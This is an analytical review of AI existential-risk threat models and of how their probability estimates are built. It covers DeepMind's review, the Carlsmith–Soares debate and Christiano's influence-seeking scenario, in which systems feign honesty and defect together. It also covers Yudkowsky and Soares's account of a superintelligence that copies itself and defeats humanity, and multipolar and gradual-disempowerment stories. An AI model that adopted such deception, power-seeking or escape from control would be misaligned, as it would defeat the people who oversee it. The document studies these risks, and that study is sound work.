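In Critch's story, companies that automate their work outcompete those that do not, until an automated economy uses up the farmland, water or oxygen that people need. The outcome is the same whichever jobs or companies are automated first, so competition looks like the dominant cause, as complexity and tight coupling did in Perrow's theory. But commenters objected that the story would not end in extinction if each AI system did what its owner wanted. Critch answered that the central problem is a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that both cooperation and alignment matter. On that reading, the catastrophe has two contributing causes with separate origins, and neither is dominant.

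Christiano's influence-seeking scenario counts as single-chain because the same training pressure made all the systems untrustworthy, even though it ends in a cascade of failures across many of them. The single-chain count would be nine if Critch's model were added, or six if Cotra's and Christiano's were moved out.

The count is this report's own, and DeepMind's team might dispute it. People disagree even about the team's own categories. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a later overview, puts Cohen's scenario closer to goal misgeneralisation than to specification gaming. The ten are also not independent, since Kenton and colleagues thought Cotra's essay might make Ngo's redundant and Carlsmith's argument covered many of the others.

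The choice of material matters more. The team covered only writings on misalignment in which the main source of risk is technical, rather than people's poor decisions about how to use AI. This tilts the count towards single chains because it leaves out most organisational failures of the kind investigators found at Three Mile Island.

### Beyond misalignment

In August 2020, two years before the review, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance a broader question, and 75 answered (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be responsible. The scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, Christiano's two, a war that AI made worse, deliberate misuse, and "other". The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each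 of the five named scenarios and 20% for "other". Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Someone who spreads probability over five scenarios has a disjunctive view of the risk, but each scenario may still be a single chain, so these answers are not evidence for many-cause explanations. The researchers were unsure which scenario was right, and nobody asked them how many causes each one would need. The survey is more useful as a measure of what DeepMind's review left out. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, so about half the probability lay elsewhere. These figures are rough, partly because the scenarios overlapped.

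*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) deals more directly with how causes combine. It builds on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, and maps the main hypotheses and disagreements as a graph, using software that can take probability estimates. In this graph, misaligned AI requires that advanced AI arrives, that nobody aligns it beforehand, and that nobody can correct it afterwards. Misalignment can lead to catastrophe in three ways. One project may gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, many influence-seeking systems may take power together, or many systems may pursue poor substitutes for human goals until civilisation goes irreversibly wrong. In a fourth outcome, AI does what people want, but they use it to compete so hard with each other that they destroy most of what they value.

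Misalignment is a common cause of three of the outcomes, and the fourth can happen without it. If every node had a number, one could run the dominance test by switching misalignment off and calculating how much risk remained. The 2021 survey suggests that researchers would not agree on the numbers. The modellers also admit that their logic is more all-or-nothing than they think is justified, and that they ignore recovery from a temporary loss of control.

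By 2025 DeepMind's list of dangers was longer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) names four areas of risk and gives each a "key driver". An adversarial user drives misuse, and an adversarial AI drives misalignment. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated and the AI does not know it is causing harm, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that was due for maintenance. Structural risks come from incentives, culture and other dynamics among many people, organisations or AI systems. A risk counts as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. None of those three could therefore be a dominant cause, although an incentive that everyone shares might be.

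The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe ones very unlikely. It leaves out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution, which a developer can do little to create. Shah and colleagues call structural risks "a much bigger category", so leaving them out does not imply that most of the danger lies elsewhere. They expect many real scenarios to involve more than one of these areas of risk. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. For such cases they recommend combining the remedies for each area, and they leave remedies specific to the combination to future work.

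In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) traces a path from hazard to harm for six risks and, drawing on Perrow, labels each path linear or non-linear. Four are linear: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control and environmental damage. Gradual loss of control and geopolitical conflict are non-linear. Four out of six is a slightly smaller share than eight out of ten, but the difference means little with so few cases. Chin also acknowledges that his labels are subjective and that each path shows only one scenario. "Linear" does not mean quite the same as single-chain, because he applies it to environmental damage, which many data centres cause together over years without any one triggering event.

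Chin also remarks that people who warn of a sudden loss of control rarely spell out the physical steps to extinction, because they argue that extinction would follow by default once someone built a misaligned superintelligence. We would expect an author who believes in a dominant cause to leave these steps out, since the route seems unimportant if the outcome is likely whichever route the system takes.

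*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) goes through the stages by which an organisation plans for, identifies, analyses, evaluates and reduces risks, and collects unsolved problems at each, rather than starting from a list of dangers. This avoids relying on one account of how AI goes wrong, but an organisation can still end up relying on one through the criteria it adopts. The paper gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A company could meet that goal and still have an accident like Three Mile Island, where several failures combined.

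### Why single chains are common

The best-documented reason is that they help researchers decide what to work on. Kenton and colleagues judged every threat model by that standard. They praised Cohen's for assumptions clear enough to test and criticised Christiano's influence-seeking scenario for not specifying which systems people automate or how those systems fail. In the slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah also says that an account of how AGI leads to catastrophe is important for finding solutions, but that the field does not yet have compelling examples.

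A critic of DeepMind's consensus model pointed out that training on human feedback already rewards deceiving people, so disaster could follow without a system that plans and seeks power, and that a story with fewer assumptions should be more probable. One of the model's authors replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which helps no one. A good detail should suggest a remedy, and the story that includes it should still cover most of the probability of catastrophe. For example, if the AI knows that it is deceiving people, researchers can look for ways to extract that knowledge. The author guessed that catastrophe with explicit deception was about twenty times as likely as catastrophe without it. If that guess is badly wrong, the field has chosen a useful story and neglected a more likely one.

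A story about a single chain is also easier to tell than one about a dozen interacting companies, because it has a protagonist. Cotra follows one company training one model, which she calls Alex, and the reviewers thought her essay accessible to newcomers.

Readers may also prefer single-chain explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told students about an alien with sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. Among other students who were told, 39% chose the single disease even when the pair was ten times as likely. On average, the students answered as if they had started out believing the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair.

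In another experiment, participants watched the cases appear on a screen, and some who chose the single disease misremembered how common it was. When the pair was twice as likely, they estimated on average that 19% of the population had the single disease. Those who chose the pair estimated 8%, and the true figure was about 7%. The preference for the single disease mostly disappeared when Lombrozo stated how many aliens had both diseases. When the odds favoured the pair three to two, the share choosing the single disease fell from 61% to 17%.

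People may find a threat model simple even if it has many steps. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, found that people care about the number of unexplained starting points in an explanation, not the number of links. Participants could attribute an alien's symptoms either to two diseases that arose separately or to the same two diseases plus a third that had caused both. The second explanation is longer but has only one starting point, and 83% chose it. When the extra disease only lengthened a single chain, 44% chose the longer explanation. The study had only 36 participants, but a follow-up with 291 had similar results.

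None of these experiments tested AI researchers, and later work suggests that the preference would be weaker for AI risk. In *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, Johnson and colleagues (2019) found that the preference is stronger for physical systems than for social ones, and Zemla and colleagues (2023) found that describing mechanisms reduces it. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo (2019) found that it is only modest when the choice is between one cause and two that jointly produce a single effect. Many-cause explanations of a catastrophe take this form.

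## Carlsmith and Soares: one route to catastrophe or many ways to fail

Joseph Carlsmith, whose threat model DeepMind's review includes, wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The paper argues from a chain of six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplied together, his estimates give about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

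Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought Carlsmith's estimate was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he put his own off-the-cuff numbers on the same six premises and got 69%.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 85% |
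| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
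| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith assigns his lowest probabilities to premises 3 and 5. On premise 3, he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many of the remaining problems unless a system managed to hide them. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control, and that people might well act after damage on that scale.

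Carlsmith called the result unstable because it ranged from about 1% to about 40%, depending on whether he used low or high estimates for the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Anyone who now takes the first two premises for granted gets about 10% by multiplying his original probabilities for the other four.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. Someone who wants to seem reasonable will avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. If they give each step about 50%, the total probability is about 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from how Carlsmith had divided up the question.

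Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had named this the multiple-stage fallacy in 2016. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method would have given him a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

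Yudkowsky described three mistakes. When people imagine that the earlier stages have happened, they do not raise their estimates for the later ones enough. They forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. And they give middling probabilities to every stage, so a longer list of stages always produces a lower final probability.

The first mistake matters most when the steps have a common cause. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, AI is hard to control, and each of six steps to catastrophe has a 95% chance of happening. In the other, AI is easy to control, and each step has a 10% chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is would give any single step 52.5%, and multiplying six of those gives 2%. The correct answer is 37%, nearly all of it from the world where AI is hard to control. Multiplying gives the correct answer if each later number takes the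 earlier steps into account. If the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step should get 87%. If the second happens too, the third should get 94%.

Carlsmith discussed these problems in his report. He also tried a version with only three premises, which again gave about 5%, but this is a weak check because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent between the versions. He had a better reply to Soares, which was that some predictions do need many separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and soon afterwards being struck by lightning during a shark attack. If a hidden factor connects the steps, a good argument should state it as a premise. For Trump, that factor might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates included a very fast take-off in AI's abilities and general human incompetence. But he saw little connection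 between how hard alignment is, how soon powerful AI arrives and how well society responds.

Yudkowsky had also ridiculed Jeff Kaufman's estimate that cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) was unlikely to work, which Kaufman had reached by multiplying the probabilities of the steps involved. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answered that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that building such a model makes a forecaster think through the steps. He had already told Yudkowsky that his probabilities were conditional, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. His request for more examples seems right, since two cannot show whether the method usually helps or hurts. In the ensuing discussion, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the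 time.

The charge also does not show which of Carlsmith's numbers is too low. If he set every premise slightly too low, the effect is moderate. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result from 5% to 12%. Replacing only his two 40% estimates with Soares's 90% and 95% raises it to 27%. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned system would win. The timing of AI contributes little. If powerful AI is certain to arrive by 2070, Carlsmith's figure becomes 8% and Soares's becomes 81%.

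### Sixteen things that must go right

Soares thought the way to test an argument like Carlsmith's was to write an equally long list of things that survival requires. He published such a list in 2022 because people kept asking how he could be so sure that humanity would hit the narrow target of catastrophe. He answered that survival is the narrow target, and put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes at over 90%.

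His list has sixteen conditions covering the state of the world, the technical work, and the organisation that first builds AGI. For instance, a leading organisation must have enough time to align its system before a rival deploys one. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one, probably under great pressure.

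This is a multiple-stage argument in which every condition must hold for humanity to survive, rather than for catastrophe to occur. If each condition has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, humanity survives only 19% of the time. Someone who thinks survival is 90% likely would have to give each condition a 99.3% chance, which sounds absurdly confident.

Soares himself conceded that the conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent people are. However many he listed, the chance of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He also granted that some conditions can substitute for others, such as when a very good technical solution makes up for a badly run team. The one thing he said would defeat the argument was people quickly becoming much more competent about AGI than they seem to be about everything else.

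With that concession, the argument no longer rests on many separate causes. Incompetence is a common cause of the sixteen failures, and on Soares's reasoning it passes the dominance test. Catastrophe stays likely while people remain incompetent, even if a few of the conditions go well, and most of the failures would become unlikely together if people became competent. His figure of over 90% therefore depends much more on his opinion of human competence than on how many failures he lists.

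Soares's main evidence was the response to COVID-19. In his comments on Carlsmith, he called the pandemic a ten-trillion-dollar warning and predicted that governments would still not stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If governments could not stop that, he saw little hope that they would restrain a profitable AI industry. Carlsmith found this fairly compelling but pointed to the public reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were much smaller disasters. The American nuclear industry's safety record since Three Mile Island supports his point. But one pandemic and one reactor accident are limited evidence, and neither the virus nor the reactor was trying to defeat the people responding to it.

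Each way of failing also depends on further premises. One of the sixteen failures is that an organisation leaks its technology. For that to end in catastrophe, somebody else has to build a dangerous system with it, the system has to seek power, and it has to defeat everyone who tries to stop it. Most of the other failures depend on the same claims. If there is only a 40% chance that power-seeking AI would defeat humanity, the total risk from misaligned AI cannot exceed 40%, however many ways there are to end up with such a system.

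Soares also had an argument for the shared premise, separate from his list. He thought an AI's power would rise abruptly as its thinking improved. For example, an AI that had worked out 90% of a design for self-replicating nanomachines would not have 90% of their effect. He therefore expected few systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so he gave Carlsmith's fifth premise a probability of 95%. Carlsmith replied that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved gradually. The main question is whether AI's power will grow gradually, as with the aeroplanes, or abruptly, as with the nanomachines, and a longer list of failures does not help to answer it.

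### An end that is easier to predict than the route

Yudkowsky and Soares made that shared premise central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out the steps of the argument. Developers build a modern AI system with an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than designing it part by part, and nobody understands the result in detail. The process rewards behaviour, so it shapes the system's drives only indirectly. Evolution similarly gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar contained energy, and humans went on to invent sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains none. A superintelligence would likewise pursue something its makers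 never intended. It would take the resources it needed, much as people clear the forests where orangutans live without wishing the animals harm, and humans would resist but lose.

The authors do not claim to know how people would lose. In an online supplement, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program. You cannot predict its moves without playing as well as it does, but you can easily predict that it will win. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes a passage from the book that makes the same point about an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go.

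If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, catastrophe clearly has one dominant cause with many routes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a long story about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic, but the forecast does not depend on those details. Sable could have bribed people or taken over power stations instead. Carlsmith's multiplication still applies, but only to the claims that every route shares, so an implausible detail in the story does not weaken the argument.

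The chess comparison supports only one of those claims, that the stronger side wins. Stockfish is an opponent because its programmers gave it the goal of winning, but whether a superintelligence would be one depends on the argument about training. The case for catastrophe depends mostly on that premise. The comparison also assumes that the two sides start equal. Stockfish's victory would be harder to predict if it began without its queen, and people would begin with control of the power supply, the laboratories and the armed forces.

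Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, disputes both claims, arguing that engineers can pause training, test the system and change it, whereas nobody supervised evolution. Other AI systems could also monitor or oppose a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods tested on AI too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first AI that is strong enough, and that nobody can safely learn from that failure. Kraus thinks they do not explain why the change from weak to strong AI should be so abrupt. A gradual change would give engineers more chances to test their methods on systems almost strong enough to kill everyone, though some system would still be the first that could do it, so the danger would remain.

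*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, published in the magazine Reason, raises a different objection. It argues that Yudkowsky and Soares make any sufficiently intelligent system dangerous by definition, because they define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. A system can predict without steering, as Google Maps does when it predicts traffic without driving anyone's car. But the objection would be more reassuring if companies were building only systems that predict. As Kraus notes, businesses are already trying to build more autonomous agents, because such agents could be profitable.

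In a review, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog estimates the probability of each premise, which lets us check which one matters most. Harms, a researcher at MIRI, quotes the estimates in a rebuttal. They are a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training fails to align them, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss, and 80% that they could then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. If we accept the chess argument completely and raise the last number to 100%, the product rises only to 3.2%. If we instead accept that alignment will fail and raise both 30% figures to 100%, it rises to 29%.

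Harms accuses the reviewer of all three of Yudkowsky's mistakes. The reviewer anticipated this, saying that every number assumes the earlier stages have gone badly. But the two alignment numbers look too independent. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably a hard problem, and better methods are more likely to fail too. Changing the second 30% to 70% raises the total to 6%. If the chance that nobody shuts the systems down also rises, from 40% to 60%, the total is 9%. Harms is right that the method pushed the estimate down, but this correction leaves it far below the near-certainty the reviewer was criticising. Harms also says that one short book should not make readers as pessimistic as its authors, whose pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and not finding them. That experience may explain their confidence, but readers cannot check it.

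### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival and ask how it could come about. They find four main ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- Such AI would destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable it.

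They treat these as four slices of Swiss cheese, so humanity is doomed only if all four fail. They define doom as extinction, near-extinction or the loss of any meaningful control over our own lives within the next few thousand years. They calculate its probability by multiplying the chance that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of working, the probability of doom is 6.25%. At 10% each it is 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. They also imagine someone who puts most hope in alignment and gives the four layers a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of working, which makes the probability of doom 21.6%.

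Cappelen and colleagues think this approach shifts the burden of proof, because optimists have to explain how humanity will survive. But an optimist need not rely on any single story, since moderate confidence in all four is enough. If each layer has a 68% chance of working, the risk falls to 1%. However, each layer's chance must be judged on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed, and 68% is a lot to expect from oversight in a world where research has succeeded, bans have failed and the resulting systems are hostile. Cappelen and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that a conflict between AI and humanity would make both alignment and oversight harder.

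Soares's comments include a short example that lists conditions for survival instead of catastrophe. In this example, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it well. Soares suggested probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These were not his own numbers, but the kind a cautious person might choose. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three conditions, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem.

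Giving every step in these arguments a 50% chance removes all the evidence and leaves only their structure:

| Structure | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs all six of Carlsmith's premises | 1.6% |
| Catastrophe needs all four survival stories to fail | 6.25% |
| Catastrophe needs all three premises of Carlsmith's short version | 12.5% |
| Survival needs all three conditions in Soares's example | 87.5% |
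| Survival needs all sixteen conditions on Soares's 2022 list | 99.998% |

Giving the same noncommittal probability to every step can therefore produce almost any answer, depending on how the argument is structured. A forecaster who has used one structure should also try one that pushes the estimate in the opposite direction, and explain any difference between the results. Someone who accepts both Carlsmith's 5% and the numbers in Soares's example, which imply 77.5%, has contradictory beliefs and must change some of them.

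Long periods cause the same trouble. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that oversight can last, because small risks add up over thousands of years. Harms, who is much more pessimistic than most people, uses a calculation of this kind as an example of bad reasoning. If someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, the chance of extinction is 63%. But a civilisation that has survived ninety such years has probably learned how to control its AI, so its risk in the next year should be much lower than 1%. Cappelen and colleagues reply in effect that AI will keep getting stronger and bring new dangers with it. Their argument needs this claim, because the length of time alone does not show that oversight is unlikely to last.

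None of these calculations accounts for a remedy that blocks one route to catastrophe but opens another. The July 2026 blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* considers several ways AI could go wrong and warns that their remedies can conflict. Restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies may reduce some dangers but could make it more likely that a few people gain too much power. A ban on AI research that relied on such restrictions would strengthen one of the four layers but might still raise the total risk. The philosophers' formula would not capture this increase, because it has no term for what people do with the control they gain.

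## Catastrophe by accumulation and interaction

Carlsmith, Soares and Yudkowsky disagree about the odds, but all three worry mainly about AI systems that seek power and take it from people. Other writers describe catastrophes that could not be traced to a single AI system or mistake.

### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described two ways disaster could happen if developers fail at intent alignment (building AI that tries to do what they want). He doubted that disaster would instead begin with one malicious system surprising its makers.

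The slow scenario depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is little help in getting Bob to work out whether he should vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to score the result. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, so it will improve faster at persuading Bob than at helping him decide. Police forces will use it to reduce complaints and make people feel safe, and eventually it will do so by suppressing complaints and hiding failures.

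For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complicated, finding the problems and fixing the measures becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people give that work to AI too and judge the results by something else they can measure. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Many people get richer for a time, and even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong.

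The more violent scenario involves systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to perform well, because good performance gets it deployed. Efforts to favour honest systems may favour those best at seeming honest. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but thought it very plausible that it would by default.

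At first these systems are useful, though now and then one fails badly, as when an automated company steals its investors' money. Eventually people rely on so much automation that they could not recover if much of it failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes some systems misbehave, the disruption puts others in situations unlike their training, and the failures spread. This resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, except that afterwards people still face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably cannot remove.

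One critic objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse and would therefore police one another. The world would also struggle to survive every national leader launching a coup on the same day, but that does not make such coups likely. Another reader replied that many Chinese commanders became warlords in the same period without much coordination. This example shows that joint defection is possible, though China's central government was already weak. Christiano's cascade needs a similar condition, either a severe shock or a common cause, such as shared training, that makes many systems defect at once.

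### Critch on competition

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes several versions of a story in which automated companies use up the resources people need and humanity dies out. Software replaces managers before engineers in one version, and engineers before managers in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

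Critch calls competition a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Someone who wanders off soon catches up, and different people may lead at different times. It may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away from the restaurant.

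Critch offers two explanations of the extinction. One is that many agents each played a significant part and none was primarily responsible. The other is that competitive pressure gradually excluded humans from control and then from existence. He considers both correct, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. So many companies can each contribute to an outcome that still has one dominant cause in the market they share.

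Christiano doubted that competition was strong enough to have this effect. He asked why a company whose AI served its shareholders would let them run out of oxygen, since keeping people alive would cost a rich economy very little. He estimated that an owner who saved 95% of their income, while everyone else saved 99%, would lose only about half their share of the world's wealth as the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third.

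Critch answered that competition would gradually weaken oversight. A company's board might at first meet regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's decisions. When rivals stop holding such meetings to move faster, the board stops too, though every board would prefer that they all continued. The AI then drifts from what the board wants. Christiano would call that AI misaligned, since a well-aligned one would not need constant correction to avoid killing its owners. The dispute is partly about the word "misaligned" and partly about whether it is easier to build AI that can safely go without the meetings or to get companies to agree to keep holding them. Critch put the chance of extinction through such a race this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at most at about 3%.

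### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, named the two general types of risk decisive and accumulative. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or permanent decline. An accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

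Her main scenario takes place in 2040. AI-written propaganda tailored to each reader has made it hard to tell real evidence from fake. Criminals have taken over household devices and used them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and people have begun to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

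Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts cause a financial crash, which leads to riots. After years of fake news, people distrust one another and the authorities, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more serious errors because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

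Kasirzadeh argues that a modest disturbance could bring down a society already weakened by earlier harms, but the trigger in her scenario, simultaneous attacks on the power grids of three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy one. Showing that the earlier harms matter would require comparing the effects of the same attack with and without them. She also considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but not that a collapse would be permanent, since most societies recovered from it.

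In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues treat humanity as safe if scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that weaker AI, used throughout the economy, government and the armed forces, could still make society fragile. If she is right, the paper's formula omits this risk. She compares it to a financial crisis. For decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so these shortages did not lead to stricter rules. Small accidents with AI might give equally little warning.

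### Bales's polycrisis

Kasirzadeh explains accumulation with general ideas about systems and one speculative story. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, looks for a mechanism between the two. He makes three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, accidents and unemployment.
- Interaction between these harms will make the total much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
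- The total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales assumes that power stays spread among many people and institutions, so nobody can defy the rest of the world. He also assumes that change is slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent is insatiable in the way the paperclip planner in Shah's threat model is. He asks what could go wrong if these assumptions hold, without arguing that they do.

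His main mechanism is that some harms reduce society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can produce unrest that weakens the state. Responding to repeated attacks uses up money and staff, as COVID-19 used up the spare capacity of British hospitals. Rich people have the most power to act but less reason to, because they can buy protection from many of the harms. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

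Suppose, as an illustration, that three harms would each do 40 units of damage if nobody responded. Society can prevent 75% of the damage when it faces one harm, 50% when it faces two and 25% when it faces all three.

| Harms at the same time | Damage without a response | Share prevented | Damage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 75% | 10 |
| Two | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Three | 120 | 25% | 90 |

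Each of the three harms does 10 units of damage alone, but together they do 90. Removing any one of them reduces the damage by 50, to 40. An analyst who had studied that harm in isolation would have expected a reduction of only 10.

The result depends on society getting worse at responding. If society learned from its first experience of AI harm to prevent 90% of all such damage, the three together would do only 12 units of damage, less than the separate harms added up. Bales acknowledges that this can happen, for example when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation, but he sets such cases aside because he is interested in how things could go very badly. That is reasonable because he only wants to show that the danger deserves study, but it means we cannot use his argument to judge how likely the danger is.

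He describes three routes from polycrisis to existential catastrophe. A few people or countries could gain extreme and lasting power. People could hand most decisions to competing AI systems that pursue narrow interests or easily measured targets, which is close to Christiano's slow scenario. Or a power-seeking AI that would have failed against a healthy society could take over one too divided to stop it.

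### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why institutions might stop serving people even if they never collapse. Companies and governments now depend on people to do the work, which gives people some control over them. That control weakens as AI outcompetes people in more roles.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the process as it affects three parts of society. In the economy, people lose their jobs and then their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, AI runs an efficient state in which citizens have little say. These changes reinforce one another until they are effectively irreversible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds an earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people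 working alone. If the teams' work reflects human values less well, the process can begin before AI replaces anyone.

Oil-rich states offer some evidence about governments that do not need their citizens' labour. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments share some of the oil money. But both still fit the theory, because Saudis and Omanis cannot vote their rulers out, and the theory is about citizens losing power, not necessarily becoming poor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but it is only a partial counterexample because it never stopped depending on its citizens' work.

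### Whether the models could be wrong

A threat model with enough interacting parts can accommodate almost any event. For example, a year without disasters might mean that society is coping, or that it is becoming fragile without anyone noticing. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful, and answers that complexity is an advantage because the world is complex and people can use the model to decide what to monitor. This does not solve the problem, because a realistic model may still rule nothing out. She concedes that researchers lack thresholds for dangerous accumulation, formal maps of the feedback loops, and methods for calculating how small risks combine, and she proposes computer simulations to fill these gaps.

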